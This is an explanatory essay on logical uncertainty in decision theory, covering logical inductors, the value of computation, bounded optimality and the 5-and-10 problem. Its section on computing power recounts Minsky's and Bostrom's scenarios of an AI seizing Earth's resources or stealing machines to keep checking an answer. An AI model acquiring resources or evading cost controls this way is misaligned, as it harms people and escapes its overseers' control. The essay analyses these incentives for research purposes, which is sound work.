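Suppose that on day n the market offers shares in the statement that the 10^n-th decimal digit of pi is a 7. The example uses the 10^n-th digit because an efficient trader would have time to calculate the nth. Suppose also that a tenth of these statements are true and that the price is always 5 cents. A trader that buys one share in each of 1,000 statements pays $50 and can expect about 100 of the shares to be worth $1 each, for a gain of about $50, or 5 cents a share.

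The trader must wait for the result of one purchase before making the next. If it bought a share every day, it would hold more and more shares in statements that the deductive process had not yet settled. Those statements might all be false as far as anyone could prove, so the trader's worst possible net worth would have no lower limit. The waits between purchases become enormous, but the trader has infinitely many days. As long as a tenth of the shares it buys pay out, its gains grow without limit. A trader facing a price of 15 cents could sell shares in the same way and also gain an average of 5 cents each. The price must therefore approach 10 cents.

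Garrabrant and colleagues prove this as a theorem about a sequence of statements, one for each day. An efficient program must be able to write the statements down, and the axioms must prove or refute each one. The sequence must also be pseudorandom with some frequency p, as tested by rules that give the ith statement a weight w_i between 0 and 1. The weights must add up to infinity, so that a rule cannot stop after a few statements. An efficient program must specify the rule, which may take account of the market's prices as long as it does so continuously. If t_i is 1 when the ith statement is true and 0 when it is false, then for every such rule the fraction

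(w_1 × t_1 + … + w_n × t_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n)

must approach p as n grows. In other words, no such rule can pick out statements that are true more or less often than the rest. If these conditions hold, the difference between p and the price of the nth statement on day n shrinks to zero.

For the statements "the 10^nth binary digit of pi is 1", p would be one half, and the digit in the bet is the 100th in the sequence. Nobody has proved that these digits are pseudorandom in the required sense. They must remain unpredictable even when the rules use the market's prices, which can take far longer to calculate than an efficient trader is allowed. Garrabrant and colleagues leave a wider margin in their example by using digits whose positions grow according to the Ackermann function, which eventually overtakes any tower of exponents of fixed height.

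If an efficient program can find a pattern in the digits, the prices have to reflect it. The digits of Champernowne's number, which lists the whole numbers in order, are easy to work out even at position 10^n. A program can therefore write down a true statement about each of them, and the price of the nth statement on day n must approach $1. The same holds for any sequence of provable statements that an efficient program can write down, however long their proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could have learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

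The frequency of true statements doesn't always settle down. For example, a sequence could have blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 statements and so on, where all the statements in a block say that the same distant digit of pi is even. One half is a sensible price for each statement, but the overall frequency keeps swinging because the statements in a block are either all true or all false, and the seventh block alone contains a million of them. The price still approaches one half under a stronger version of the theorem, in which the sequence is tested only with rules that limit the weight they place on new statements while earlier answers are outstanding.

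### From a probability to an expected reward

A reward may take more than two values, so the agent needs an expected value as well as a probability. Garrabrant and colleagues define a logically uncertain variable as a formula that can be proved from the axioms to be satisfied by exactly one number. Examples include "the 10^100th binary digit of pi" and "1 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 otherwise".

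The usual sum of values multiplied by probabilities can go wrong here. A logical inductor may not yet have learned that a variable has only one value, in which case it could give high probabilities to several values at once, and the sum would be too large. The definition avoids this by asking how likely the variable is to exceed each of a series of thresholds. For a variable X between 0 and 1, prices P and a whole number k, the estimate is

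E(X) = (1/k) × [P(X > 0) + P(X > 1/k) + P(X > 2/k) + … + P(X > (k−1)/k)].

Each of the k probabilities is at most 1, so their average is too. The definition sets k equal to n on day n, so the estimates become finer over time.

Suppose a reward is one tenth of a distant decimal digit of pi, so that a 7 gives a reward of 0.7, and the market gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. With k = 10, the reward exceeds 0 with probability 0.9, exceeds 0.1 with probability 0.8, and so on, down to probability 0 of exceeding 0.9. These probabilities sum to 4.5, and dividing by 10 gives an expected reward of 0.45, which is also the average of the ten possible rewards.

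Option A in the original bet pays a binary digit, which exceeds each threshold from 0 to (k−1)/k only if it is 1. If the market gives this a probability of one half, all k terms are about 0.5. Option A's expected reward is their average, also about 0.5, against 0.6 for option B. Expected values also add up in the long run, so the estimate for a reward that is the sum of two such digits approaches the sum of their separate estimates.

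A logical inductor's estimates also approach its expected future estimates. If its estimate of a reward were predictably going to rise next week, a trader could profit by buying now and selling then, so the estimate has to rise today. Its estimate for a particular digit may still be expected to change once the digit is proved, as long as the possible rises and falls balance on average.

The reward may even depend on the estimate itself. Suppose each day's ticket pays $1 if its price that day is below 80 cents, and nothing otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 80 cents. It gets so close that an efficient trader cannot tell which side it is on, and must treat the ticket as having about an 80% chance of paying.

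Rewards that depend on facts the axioms cannot settle behave differently. Suppose the binary digits of pi never contain a run of 1,000 ones, but the axioms are too weak to prove this. A trader could buy one share in the existence of such a run when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. Each share might still be worth $1 because the axioms cannot rule out a run, so the trader's possible gains would be unlimited if the price fell to zero. The price must therefore settle above zero.

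The result changes if the reward has a deadline. Suppose the reward on day n depends on whether a search finds the run within 10^n steps. If the run does not exist, the price of the statement that the search will succeed in time approaches zero as n grows. The same holds for a deadline set by any computable function of n. The agent can therefore learn not to expect the reward by any such deadline, while still valuing the same reward above zero when it has no deadline.

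### What the guarantees leave out

These theorems all describe long-run behavior, but the agent has to value one digit at one time. If someone changes a logical inductor's price for the 10^100th digit on day 100 to 99 cents, it is still a logical inductor, because the criterion allows any changes to the prices on a finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that someone could even set every price to zero on day 23. The criterion therefore does not imply that 0.5 is the right price for the digit in the bet.

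A particular algorithm produces a particular number on day 100, and that number will be close to 0.5 if the algorithm has learned the pattern by then. But the theorem gives no date by which it will have done so. For provable statements in general, no computable rule can predict when the price will come within a given distance of $1 and stay there. With such a rule, a program could determine whether any given statement was provable. It would search for a proof while also checking whether the price was still too low after the predicted date. Since the price of an unprovable statement settles below $1, one of the two searches would always succeed. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can determine provability for every statement of ordinary arithmetic.

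The algorithm is also far too slow to use. For each set of prices it tries, it checks the firm's gains under every way of labelling the traded statements true or false. If the traders deal in only 100 statements, there are 2^100 labellings, or about 10^30. A machine checking 10^18 of them a second would need about 40,000 years for one set of prices. Garrabrant and colleagues did not try to make the algorithm fast, and they call it impractical. A better search might avoid much of this work, but the theorems do not guarantee that.

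An agent also cannot tell a logical inductor which question matters. The algorithm works through its traders in a fixed order, whether or not anyone has bet on the statements they trade. Garrabrant and colleagues list focusing on the claims relevant to a decision among the goals their method does not meet. Savage's request for a theory that accounts for the effort of thinking therefore remains unmet.

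A logical inductor can remain uncertain of a claim about every number, even after checking more and more cases and finding no exceptions. Eventual certainty would be a natural requirement, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no program can approximate beliefs that meet it, are consistent in even a weak sense, and never rule out a statement that the axioms leave open. If a reward depends on a true claim of this kind that the axioms cannot prove, the inductor's estimate of the reward stays below the full payment forever.

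Each of a logical inductor's prices converges to a limit, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high, and the limiting prices obey all the laws of probability. But a market that used these limiting prices from the first day would fail the logical induction criterion. The limiting price of a false statement about a digit is zero, so a trader can take any number of shares for nothing before the deductive process refutes the statement. Until then, each share might be worth $1 as far as anyone has proved. By taking more shares each day, always in statements not yet refuted, the trader can increase its possible net worth without bound while risking no money.

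Faster proofs would not solve the problem, because a similar strategy works with statements that the axioms never settle. Suppose there are m such statements and every combination of true and false remains possible. The prices of the 2^m combinations add up to $1, so at least one combination costs no more than 1/2^m dollars. If prices don't change, a trader can spend $1 on each combination in turn, selling its shares to get the dollar back before buying the next. When it reaches the cheap combination, it holds at least 2^m shares, each of which might be worth $1. By increasing m, it can make its possible net worth as large as it likes without ever risking more than $1. With a real logical inductor, however, the price could fall before the trader sold its shares.

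One reply is that the criterion is too strict, because it counts gains in possibilities to which the final prices give zero probability. A weaker criterion could require the possibilities in which the trader gets rich to have positive probability together. Another suggestion is to count only gains that last, since the trader in the last example is rich only for a day at a time, but constant prices would still fail. A more careful trader can bet on a longer and longer combination of unsettled statements, spending half a dollar, a quarter, an eighth and so on as the price falls at least as fast. If all the statements are true, it gains at least one more dollar at each stage and keeps it. The change based on probability is therefore more promising.

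For an agent betting on a digit, this failure matters less than the lack of a timetable. The final price of any statement about a digit is 0 or 1, and the agent would gladly use that price. But the failure does show that meeting the criterion depends partly on what the deductive process has proved so far, and not only on how accurate the prices are, so even perfect foresight can fail it.

### Judging estimates by their average error

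In 2016, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a different standard, without traders or a market. An *optimal polynomial-time estimator* is an efficient algorithm that answers questions drawn at random from a known distribution. No other efficient algorithm can have a lower average squared error, except by an amount that shrinks to zero as the questions get larger.

For the digits of pi, a question of size n might be to estimate a binary digit at a random position between 10^n and 10^(n+1). If the digits are evenly spread and no efficient algorithm can predict them, an algorithm that always answers g has an average squared error of

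½ × (1 − g)² + ½ × g² = ¼ + (g − ½)².

The average error is smallest, at 0.25, when g is one half. An answer of 0.6 raises it to 0.26. Choosing g to minimize the average error gives the same expected reward as logical induction, and it is easier to see why.

A logical inductor needs no distribution of questions and learns as proofs arrive, while Kosoy and Appel's estimator has to be good on average over a distribution from the outset, for each size of question. Some of their existence proofs also give the algorithm a little extra information for each size. The choice of distribution matters too. If the position were drawn at random between 10^100 and 10^101, 0.5 would be a sensible answer, but the bet names a single position. If the distribution always chose that position for questions of size 100, an algorithm with one extra bit of information could store the digit.

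## When to compute and when to guess

An agent that values a reward at 0.5 because it depends on a distant digit of pi is guessing. If the digit is early enough, the agent can calculate it before choosing. Savage complained that his theory always required this, even when the calculation cost more than the prize. The obvious remedy is to treat computing as an act with a cost, and to compute only when the expected benefit exceeds that cost.

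### What knowing the digit is worth

Suppose option A pays a binary digit of pi, option B pays a certain amount x between 0 and 1, and the agent thinks that a 0 and a 1 are equally likely. If it guesses, it takes A when x is below 0.5 and B when x is above 0.5. If it knows the digit, it takes A when the digit is 1 and B when the digit is 0. Before it does the calculation, it therefore expects to get

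½ × 1 + ½ × x = (1 + x)/2.

The value of knowing the digit is the agent's expected reward when it knows the digit, (1 + x)/2, minus its expected reward from the best guess. When x is at least ½, this is (1 + x)/2 − x = (1 − x)/2. When x is less than ½, it is (1 + x)/2 − ½ = x/2. In the original bet x is 0.6, so the agent expects 0.8 if it knows the digit and 0.6 if it guesses. It should compute the digit only if the penalty for computing it is less than 0.2. The value is highest, at 0.25, when x is 0.5 and the agent has no reason to prefer either option.

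A less reliable calculation is worth less. Suppose a quick program prints the correct digit with probability a, and x is 0.6. If a is 0.8, the agent takes A when the program prints 1 and B when it prints 0. The agent gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 when the program prints 1, which happens half the time, so the program is worth 0.1. If a is between 0.5 and 0.6, the program is worth nothing, because the agent would take B whatever it printed.

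Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built a general theory of the *value of computation* around 1990. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, summarises a chapter of their book, which gives two reasons not to compute: the time spent may outweigh the gain, or the result may not change the choice. Their theory assumes that the agent knows what each act leads to, but not how good that outcome is. The bet on pi fits, since the agent knows that A pays the digit. The agent also needs a forecast of how each computation might change its estimates.

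An agent that evaluates computation one step at a time can make bad decisions. Halfway through Bailey, Borwein and Plouffe's calculation of a single binary digit, the agent still knows nothing useful about the digit, because the remaining terms of the sum could change it to either value. The first half of the work therefore has no value by itself. An agent that looks only one step ahead would never start, even if the whole calculation reduced its reward by 0.1 and knowing the digit increased its expected reward by 0.2. To avoid this, the agent has to evaluate sequences of steps, and there are far more of those than single steps.

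### The regress

The agent also needs to know the price. Suppose the calculation costs either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average cost is 0.3, which is more than 0.2, so the agent should take B. But if it could find out the cost first, it would compute in the cheap case and gain 0.1. Finding out the cost is therefore worth 0.05. (If it simply started and gave up after spending 0.1, it would break even on average.)

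Estimating how much work a calculation will take is itself a calculation, and the agent may not know how much work that will take either. The same problem arises for each further estimate. Thorstad (2022) calls this the regress problem and counts it as one of two paradoxes of bounded rationality, the study of how agents with limited thinking ability should make decisions.

I. J. Good wrote about the time and effort of thinking well before Savage did. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, quote Good's remark from 1952 that "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred". In 1971 Good gave the name *type II rationality* to maximising expected utility after accounting for the time and effort of deliberation. Hacking's rules fit well with this idea because they let a calculation change someone's probabilities much as an observation would, so the person can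 judge the value of either in the same way. But neither Good's definition nor Hacking's rules explain how an agent could find the best amount of deliberation without deliberating about it.

For a small bet, how the agent organises its thinking hardly matters. Its expected reward cannot exceed 0.8 with any approach, so taking B immediately loses at most 0.2. The possible loss grows with the stakes, so a bet worth millions could justify a lot of thought about how long to think.

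### Choosing a program

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object that type II rationality optimises the wrong thing. They consider a chess program with a time limit for each move. To be type II rational, the program would have to examine whichever sequence of positions led to the best move within that limit, and finding that sequence may be harder than choosing the move.

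Their alternative, *bounded optimality*, is a standard for judging programs. *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017) explains that a machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them does as well as any other in the environments the designer has in mind. If V(l, M, E) is the expected utility when machine M runs program l in environment E, a bounded-optimal program is an l that maximizes V. Because V measures the result of actually running the program, it accounts for the effect of any time the program spends deciding how long to think.

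Suppose an agent will face many bets on different digits of pi, with x always 0.6. Calculating a digit takes n terms, where n depends on the digit's position, and each term subtracts 10^−12 from the agent's reward. A very good program for this would be "if n is below 200 billion, compute the digit; otherwise, take B", since calculating 200 billion terms subtracts 0.2. The program makes one comparison and then acts, so it causes no regress while it runs.

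To find the program, the designer still had to know the machine, how much computation each term takes, and what kinds of bet would come up. Bounded optimality moves the regress to the design stage, where the designer can do the work once for many bets. Russell and Subramanian show how to construct such programs for a simple class of machines, and illustrate their results with a model of an automated mail-sorting facility. They also define a weaker standard, which requires only that, on hard enough problems, the program would do at least as well as any other if its machine were faster by some fixed factor.

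Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory can specify how best to use, say, ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem. Their boundedly rational inductive agents are instead meant to learn to choose well over a long series of decisions.

Applying bounded optimality to a single bet on one named digit gives a strange result. The best program is "take A" if the digit is 1 and "take B" if it is 0. Neither program does any calculation, but the designer cannot tell which one is best without computing the digit.

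### Halpern and Pass's primality test

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass face the same difficulty in their theory of costly computation. In their main example, someone sees a number and has to say whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and saying "pass" earns $1. They suggest that many people would pass on all but simple numbers. (Computers can test very large numbers quickly, so they assume that the person does not have one.)

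If the person chooses a program after seeing the number, the best one is again trivial, since it prints "prime" or "not prime" and stops. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, deal with this by giving the agent probabilities for what each program will print, whether that will be right and how long it will take. Some of the possibilities are mathematically impossible, such as a state in which 15 is prime. The agent then chooses the program M with the highest expected utility,

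EU(M) = the sum over all states s of P(s) × u(M's answer in s, M's cost in s).

In their more detailed version, a correct answer earns 10, passing earns 1, and a program that runs for more than 2^20 steps (about a million) loses 10. Suppose the agent is sure that a program is always right but gives it only a 2/3 chance of finishing in time. Running the program is worth 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × (10 − 10), or about 6.7. If the agent adds an instruction to pass just before the limit, the value rises to 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 1 = 7, compared with 1 for passing immediately.

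The theory can also be used to calculate the value of a better method. Halpern and Pass consider someone who knows that a fast and reliable primality test exists, but not which program it is. If the number is equally likely to be prime or not, the person's best current program may be worth little more than 1, so learning the right one is worth nearly 9. Learning it is worth much less if the number is picked at random from all those below 2^40. Only about 1 in 27 of these is prime, so a program that always prints "not prime" is right about 96% of the time.

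This also casts doubt on the advice to pass. With payoffs of $1,000 and −$1,000, guessing beats passing whenever the person is more than 50.05% sure. For a random number near 10^100, saying "not prime" without calculating would earn about $991 on average. Passing makes sense if the person dislikes risk, or if whoever chose the number made primes about as likely as non-primes.

In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) use a harsher game. The player sees a random odd number with n binary digits and earns $2 for correctly saying whether it is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, or earns $1 for playing safe. Guessing is therefore worthwhile only with at least about 99.9% confidence. Halpern and Pass expect most people to play safe as n grows, because computing the answer eventually takes more effort than the extra dollar is worth. But primes also become rarer. Beyond about 2,900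 binary digits, fewer than one odd number in 1,002 is prime, so answering "composite" without testing the number becomes better than playing safe.

Ordinary decision theory cannot explain why anyone would pay for help with a calculation. In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits contains a secret worth $1,000,000. The first 20 digits contain no information about the secret, so the usual calculation gives them no value. Without help, an agent with time to try 2^20 combinations has a 1 in 2^20 chance of opening the safe, so the attempt is worth about 95 cents. If the agent knows the first 20 digits, it can try every remaining combination and is certain to succeed.

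The theory stops the regress by assuming that the agent starts with all the probabilities it needs and does not have to compute them. The 2014 version assumes that players already know how much computation every program takes, and it does not count the computation needed to find the best one. Halpern and Pass think this is reasonable for people with enough experience of the programs. In 2011 they allowed the agent to be unsure about running times, but acknowledged that calculating the probabilities would also take computation.

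### Learning which programs to run

An agent could get such beliefs from experience. In 2019 Vanessa Kosoy proposed *Turing reinforcement learning*, in which an agent attached to a computer learns to make better choices by trial and error, using the rewards that follow. The agent can act in the outside world or ask the computer to run any program for a limited time. It assumes from the start that the computer's answers will be consistent with each other, and it learns from experience which programs are worth running and when.

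Suppose the agent buys numbered tickets, and a ticket pays out if its number is prime. After seeing some low-numbered tickets pay out, the agent could guess the rule "a ticket pays if trying every possible divisor finds none". The rule is short, so the agent needs few examples to learn it. But trying every divisor of a 40-digit number could take 10^20 steps, or about 3,000 years at a billion steps a second. Another program tests such a number in a fraction of a second, but it is longer, so the agent would need to see many more tickets to learn it directly.

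In Kosoy's proposal, the agent can use its spare time to run both programs on numbers small enough for either, and learn that they always agree. It can then combine this fact with the simple rule about tickets to work out what a 40-digit ticket is worth before it has seen one pay. The number of tickets it needs should depend only on how complicated the rule is, while the number of practice runs should depend on how complicated the mathematical fact is.

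Kosoy suggested that one could turn this into a precise theorem, but did not prove one, and called the idea half-baked. The proposal plausibly avoids the regress, because the learning procedure is fixed and the agent does not have to justify each step. But the procedure itself takes computation to run, and the agent will make poor choices while it learns.

Some programs take too long to run, including every known program for computing the 10^100th binary digit of pi. Abram Demski argued that an agent could practise its reasoning on programs that finish and then apply it to those that take too long. Kosoy agreed, but thought that the agent could do this without formal logic. It might learn from earlier digits of pi that about half are 1s and that none of its programs predicts them. It would then go back to guessing a probability of 0.5 for the distant digit, with some evidence that more computing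 wouldn't help.

### The incentive to gather computing power

In all these theories, the agent stops computing because computing carries a penalty. Without one, any calculation that might raise the expected reward is worth doing, and any machine that could help is worth having. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky reportedly suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, and has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed.

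When Minsky made the suggestion, nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true. Checking the relevant points one by one could have refuted it but never proved it, so a machine that relied on checking could always have used more computers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a similar example in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A machine whose only goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware. Bostrom also argues that such a machine might not stop after it succeeds. A machine told to make a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made enough, so it can always use more resources to check its count. Similarly, a machine that has found a proof can always use more resources to check it for mistakes.

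Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge worked with Anthropic's AI model Claude on the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses full confidence in the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound.

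Even an answer that mathematicians consider settled could conceivably be wrong, because set theory or the hardware could be at fault. Bostrom's argument applies whenever the probability of error is above zero. Suppose a machine gets 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and assigns a one in a billion probability to being wrong. A further check that would find and correct half of such errors raises its expected reward by 5 × 10^−10. If computing doesn't reduce the reward and the machine has no other goals, that increase is enough reason to run the check and to acquire the hardware for it.

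The argument depends on what the reward is for. If the machine is rewarded when a proof checker accepts its proof, and its only goal is to receive that reward, it gains nothing from checking the mathematics further afterwards. It might still have reason to confirm that it really received the reward, or to protect it. If its goal is to be right about the hypothesis, whether or not anyone confirms it, receiving a reward doesn't remove its incentive to keep checking.

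A deadline removes any reason to compute after it has passed, but it can create a reason to gather computers beforehand. This incentive is strongest when the answer is just out of reach. Suppose the agent is offered the bet with x = 0.6 on a digit that takes 10^24 terms to calculate. A machine that handles 10^18 terms a second would need nearly 12 days. Without a deadline, a patient agent could use one machine and wait. If it must choose within a day, it needs 12 machines, and getting the other 11 is worth up to 0.2. For the 10^100th digit, even a vast number of machines would not help unless the agent hoped to find a faster method.

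Capping the reward does not remove the incentive either. The machine with the proof can never get more than 1, but it still gains from reducing its doubt. A designer could instead give the full reward once the probability of a correct answer reaches 99%, so that further certainty adds nothing. This is an improvement, but taking over many computers remains one way to reach 99%, and the rule gives the machine no reason to prefer a more modest one. The machine may also doubt whether it has reached 99%, which gives it something new to check.

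Charging for computing deals with the problem more directly. At 0.01 per machine per day, the digit in the last bet costs about 0.12 to calculate, so the agent should rent the machines. At 0.02 it costs about 0.23, and the agent should guess. The machine with the proof would stop checking as soon as a check cost more than 5 × 10^−10. But a charge works only if the agent pays it for every machine it uses. If the designer bills the agent for rented machines but fails to notice stolen ones, a higher charge makes stealing more attractive.

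## Choosing between options whose rewards are uncertain

An agent can choose the option with the highest estimated reward. In the bet on the 10^100th binary digit of pi, it compares 0.5 with 0.6 and takes the certain 0.6. This rule is risky when the agent is a program, because the agent can also have beliefs about what it will choose. A program's output is a logical fact, so a logical inductor assigns a probability to "the agent bets on the digit" as it does to "the digit is 1". The estimate for an option is then the reward the agent expects if it takes that option. If the agent never takes the option, experience can't correct the estimate.

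### Five dollars or ten

In the *5-and-10 problem*, an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about the money. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives a version in which the agent faces this choice every day and uses a logical inductor to estimate its reward. If A is the amount it takes, its reward is U = A/10, so the $5 earns 0.5 and the $10 earns 1. The agent compares E(U | A = 5), its expected reward given that it takes the $5, with E(U | A = 10). It takes the $5 if the first is higher and the $10 otherwise.

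Some logical inductors lead this agent to take the 5 day after day. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets heavily that the reward will be 0.5 if the agent takes the 5 and about 0 if the agent takes the 10. The market's estimates move to 0.5 and 0, so the agent takes the 5. The trader's bet about the 5 was accurate, and its bet about the 10, though badly wrong, is void because the agent didn't take the 10. The trader has lost nothing and can do the same the next day.

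A trader can build such a conditional bet out of ordinary shares. To bet at a price of c that Y is true if X is true, it buys one share in "X and Y" and sells c shares in X. If X is false, all these shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. If X is true, the trader gains 1 − c when Y is true and loses c when Y is false. The deal costs nothing to enter when c equals P(X and Y)/P(X), which is the definition of the probability of Y given X. In Garrabrant's example, X is "the agent takes the 10", which is always false, so a trader that knows what the 10 is worth cannot profit from knowing it and never earns enough to outbid the rich trader.

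In the discussion of Garrabrant's post, a reader asked whether a trader with most of the money was representative. The researcher Sam Eisenstat replied that logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to study worst cases, and that he expected these to correspond to real problems in very capable agents. The reader also suggested giving other traders enough money before each decision to keep the probability of every option above some minimum. Eisenstat answered that this would not hurt the rich trader, because its bets about the 10 lose money only if the agent actually takes the 10, whatever probability the market assigns to that.

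Agents that rely on proofs can make the same mistake. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if the agent takes the 5 it gets x, and if it takes the 10 it gets y", where x is greater than y. The agent takes the 5 if it finds such a proof and the 10 otherwise. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the 5.

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the 5. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second, because in classical logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent's proof system can prove this. By Martin Löb's 1955 theorem, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. The agent therefore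 finds a proof of P and takes the 5.

Eisenstat pointed out that proofs can also solve Garrabrant's version. The statement "if the agent takes the 10, its reward is 1" has a short proof, because the reward is A/10 by definition. Suppose a logical inductor gives probability 1 to everything proved so far and its prices obey the elementary rules for "and", "or" and "not". Then the price of "the agent takes the 10 and gets less than 1" must be 0. As long as the agent gives a positive probability to taking the 10, its estimate of the reward for taking the 10 is 1, and the rich trader cannot lower it.

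But Eisenstat regarded the two notes as an illustration. Garrabrant is concerned with rewards that the agent cannot prove anything useful about in the time it has, such as one that depends on a distant digit of pi, so the agent has to generalise from experience. Demski and Garrabrant also warn that proofs become less reliable in such cases. An agent that acts on the shortest proof it finds takes the $10 when the payment rule is simple. But if the same payment comes from a program that is harder to predict, the shortest proof can be misleading, like the proof of P.

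### Trying options at random

No real agent can be certain what it will do, since its hardware might fail. This uncertainty prevents the definition of P(Y given X) from dividing by zero, but it does not make the estimates sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be bad because it goes right only when it is damaged. If it goes left for that reason, it is making a mistake.

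*Random exploration* makes the agent try each option occasionally. Garrabrant's version uses a small probability ε, say 1%. If the agent assigns a probability below ε to taking one of the options, it takes that option. Otherwise, it takes the option with the higher estimate. The agent can no longer be almost certain that it will not take the 10, because that would cause it to take the 10. Whenever it takes the 10, the rich trader loses its bets. In the long run, the agent takes the 10 in all but about 1% of rounds.

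Its average reward is then 0.995 instead of 1, which is a small loss in this example. But an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day would take a bad option about ten times a day, and one of these could be disastrous.

The agent could explore less and less, for example with probability 1/n on day n. This should not cause it to stop exploring altogether. If it did, a trader could sell a share in "the agent explores today" for 1/n dollars every day and earn an unlimited amount, since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. *A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* explains that this argument can fail when the market takes a long time to settle bets on whether the agent explored. As with bets on distant digits of pi, the trader has to limit its possible debt by waiting for each result before it sells again, so its total earnings may be limited too. If the result for day n arrives on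 day n², a trader that starts on day 2 and sells one share at a time can sell only on days 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, and it never earns more than 82 cents in total.

Exploration can also give the wrong answer when the reward depends on how others expect the agent to act. Garrabrant illustrates this by changing the reward to

U = (A + 100 × P(A = 5)) / 1000,

where P(A = 5) is the probability that the agent's own logical inductor gives to its taking the 5. The agent gets a little more for taking the 10, but a lot more if the inductor expects it to take the 5. This resembles *Newcomb's problem*, in which a predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a smaller sum behind. With ε at 1%, the rewards are as follows.

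| Usual choice | Reward in a round when it takes the 5 | Reward in a round when it takes the 10 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5, in 99% of rounds | 0.104 | 0.109 | 0.104 |
| The 10, in 99% of rounds | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

An agent that usually takes the 5 earns more than nine times as much as one that usually takes the 10. But the inductor cannot predict when the agent will explore, so P(A = 5) is the same whichever note the agent takes in a particular round. Whichever note the agent usually takes, its reward is therefore 0.005 higher in the rounds when it takes the 10. As a result, it learns to take the 10 and misses the larger reward.

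Demski and Garrabrant give a more everyday example. An agent that explores at random applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The agent might get away with stealing as a rare experiment, because the interviewer may be unable to predict it or may not think a single lapse worth punishing. But if the agent stole habitually, it would lose the job. Its experiments therefore mislead it about what would happen if it stole regularly.

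A natural remedy is to explore in a way that others can predict, but according to *Predictable Exploration*, the agent's own inductor may be able to predict it too. If so, the agent knows which option it is about to take, and its estimates for the other options are as unreliable as they were without exploration.

### Promises and tests

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid estimating the rewards of options that the agent does not take. In *How to do conceptual research*, a 2024 interview, Caspar Oesterheld says the idea came from asking how to build an agent that follows *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the option with the highest expected reward given that the agent takes it. This question led to the *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA.

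In each round t, the agent sees the available options, chooses one, and gives an estimate e_t of the reward it will get. It then receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The theory does not define what reward the other options would have given.

A *strategy*, which Oesterheld and colleagues call a hypothesis, recommends an option in each round t and promises a reward, h_t. The agent must consider every strategy in some class, usually all those a program can compute within a time limit that may grow with t. A BRIA must meet two conditions.

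- It does not overestimate its rewards on average. For any margin above zero, there must be a round after which the average of e_t − r_t over all rounds so far stays below that margin.
- It *covers* every strategy in the class. This means that it rejects the strategy only finitely many times, or that the strategy keeps failing tests badly enough to justify the rejections.

The agent *rejects* a strategy in round t if the strategy promises more than the agent's estimate, that is, if h_t > e_t. A *test set* is a set of rounds in which the agent took the option that the strategy recommended. The strategy's *record* is the sum of r_t − h_t over the test rounds so far. If the agent rejects a strategy infinitely often, there must be a test set for which the record goes to minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects the strategy.

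For example, suppose a strategy always promises 0.9 but earns 0.6 in each test. Its record is −0.3 after one test and −300 after a thousand, so the agent can keep rejecting the strategy as long as the tests continue. The tests can become rarer over time. If the agent runs them only in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the average reward it loses to testing per round shrinks to zero. The agent does not have to test strategies that promise no more than it already expects to earn.

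These conditions solve the 5-and-10 problem. A strategy that takes the 10 and promises a reward of 1 keeps its promise in every test, so its record is always 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate must be 1 in every round, and the agent can avoid overestimating only by taking the 10 in almost every round. In the betting market, the rich trader could lower the estimate for an option that the agent never took. A strategy cannot do this to a rival, because it promises a reward only for the option it recommends.

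Oesterheld and colleagues explain why the agent could not just follow whichever strategy had earned the most in tests. Suppose that each option is a number and gives that number as its reward. Odd rounds offer 0.2 and 0.4, and even rounds offer 0.6 and 0.9. One strategy always takes the larger number, and a timid strategy takes the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one. If the agent tests the larger-number strategy only in odd rounds and the timid strategy only in even rounds, their average rewards are 0.4 and 0.6, so the timid strategy looks better. With promises, the timing of the tests does not matter in this example, because the larger-number strategy can promise exactly the number it takes and always keep that promise.

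Testing at random would also remove the bias. But Oesterheld and colleagues wanted a theory that works even if the environment can predict any source of randomness the agent has.

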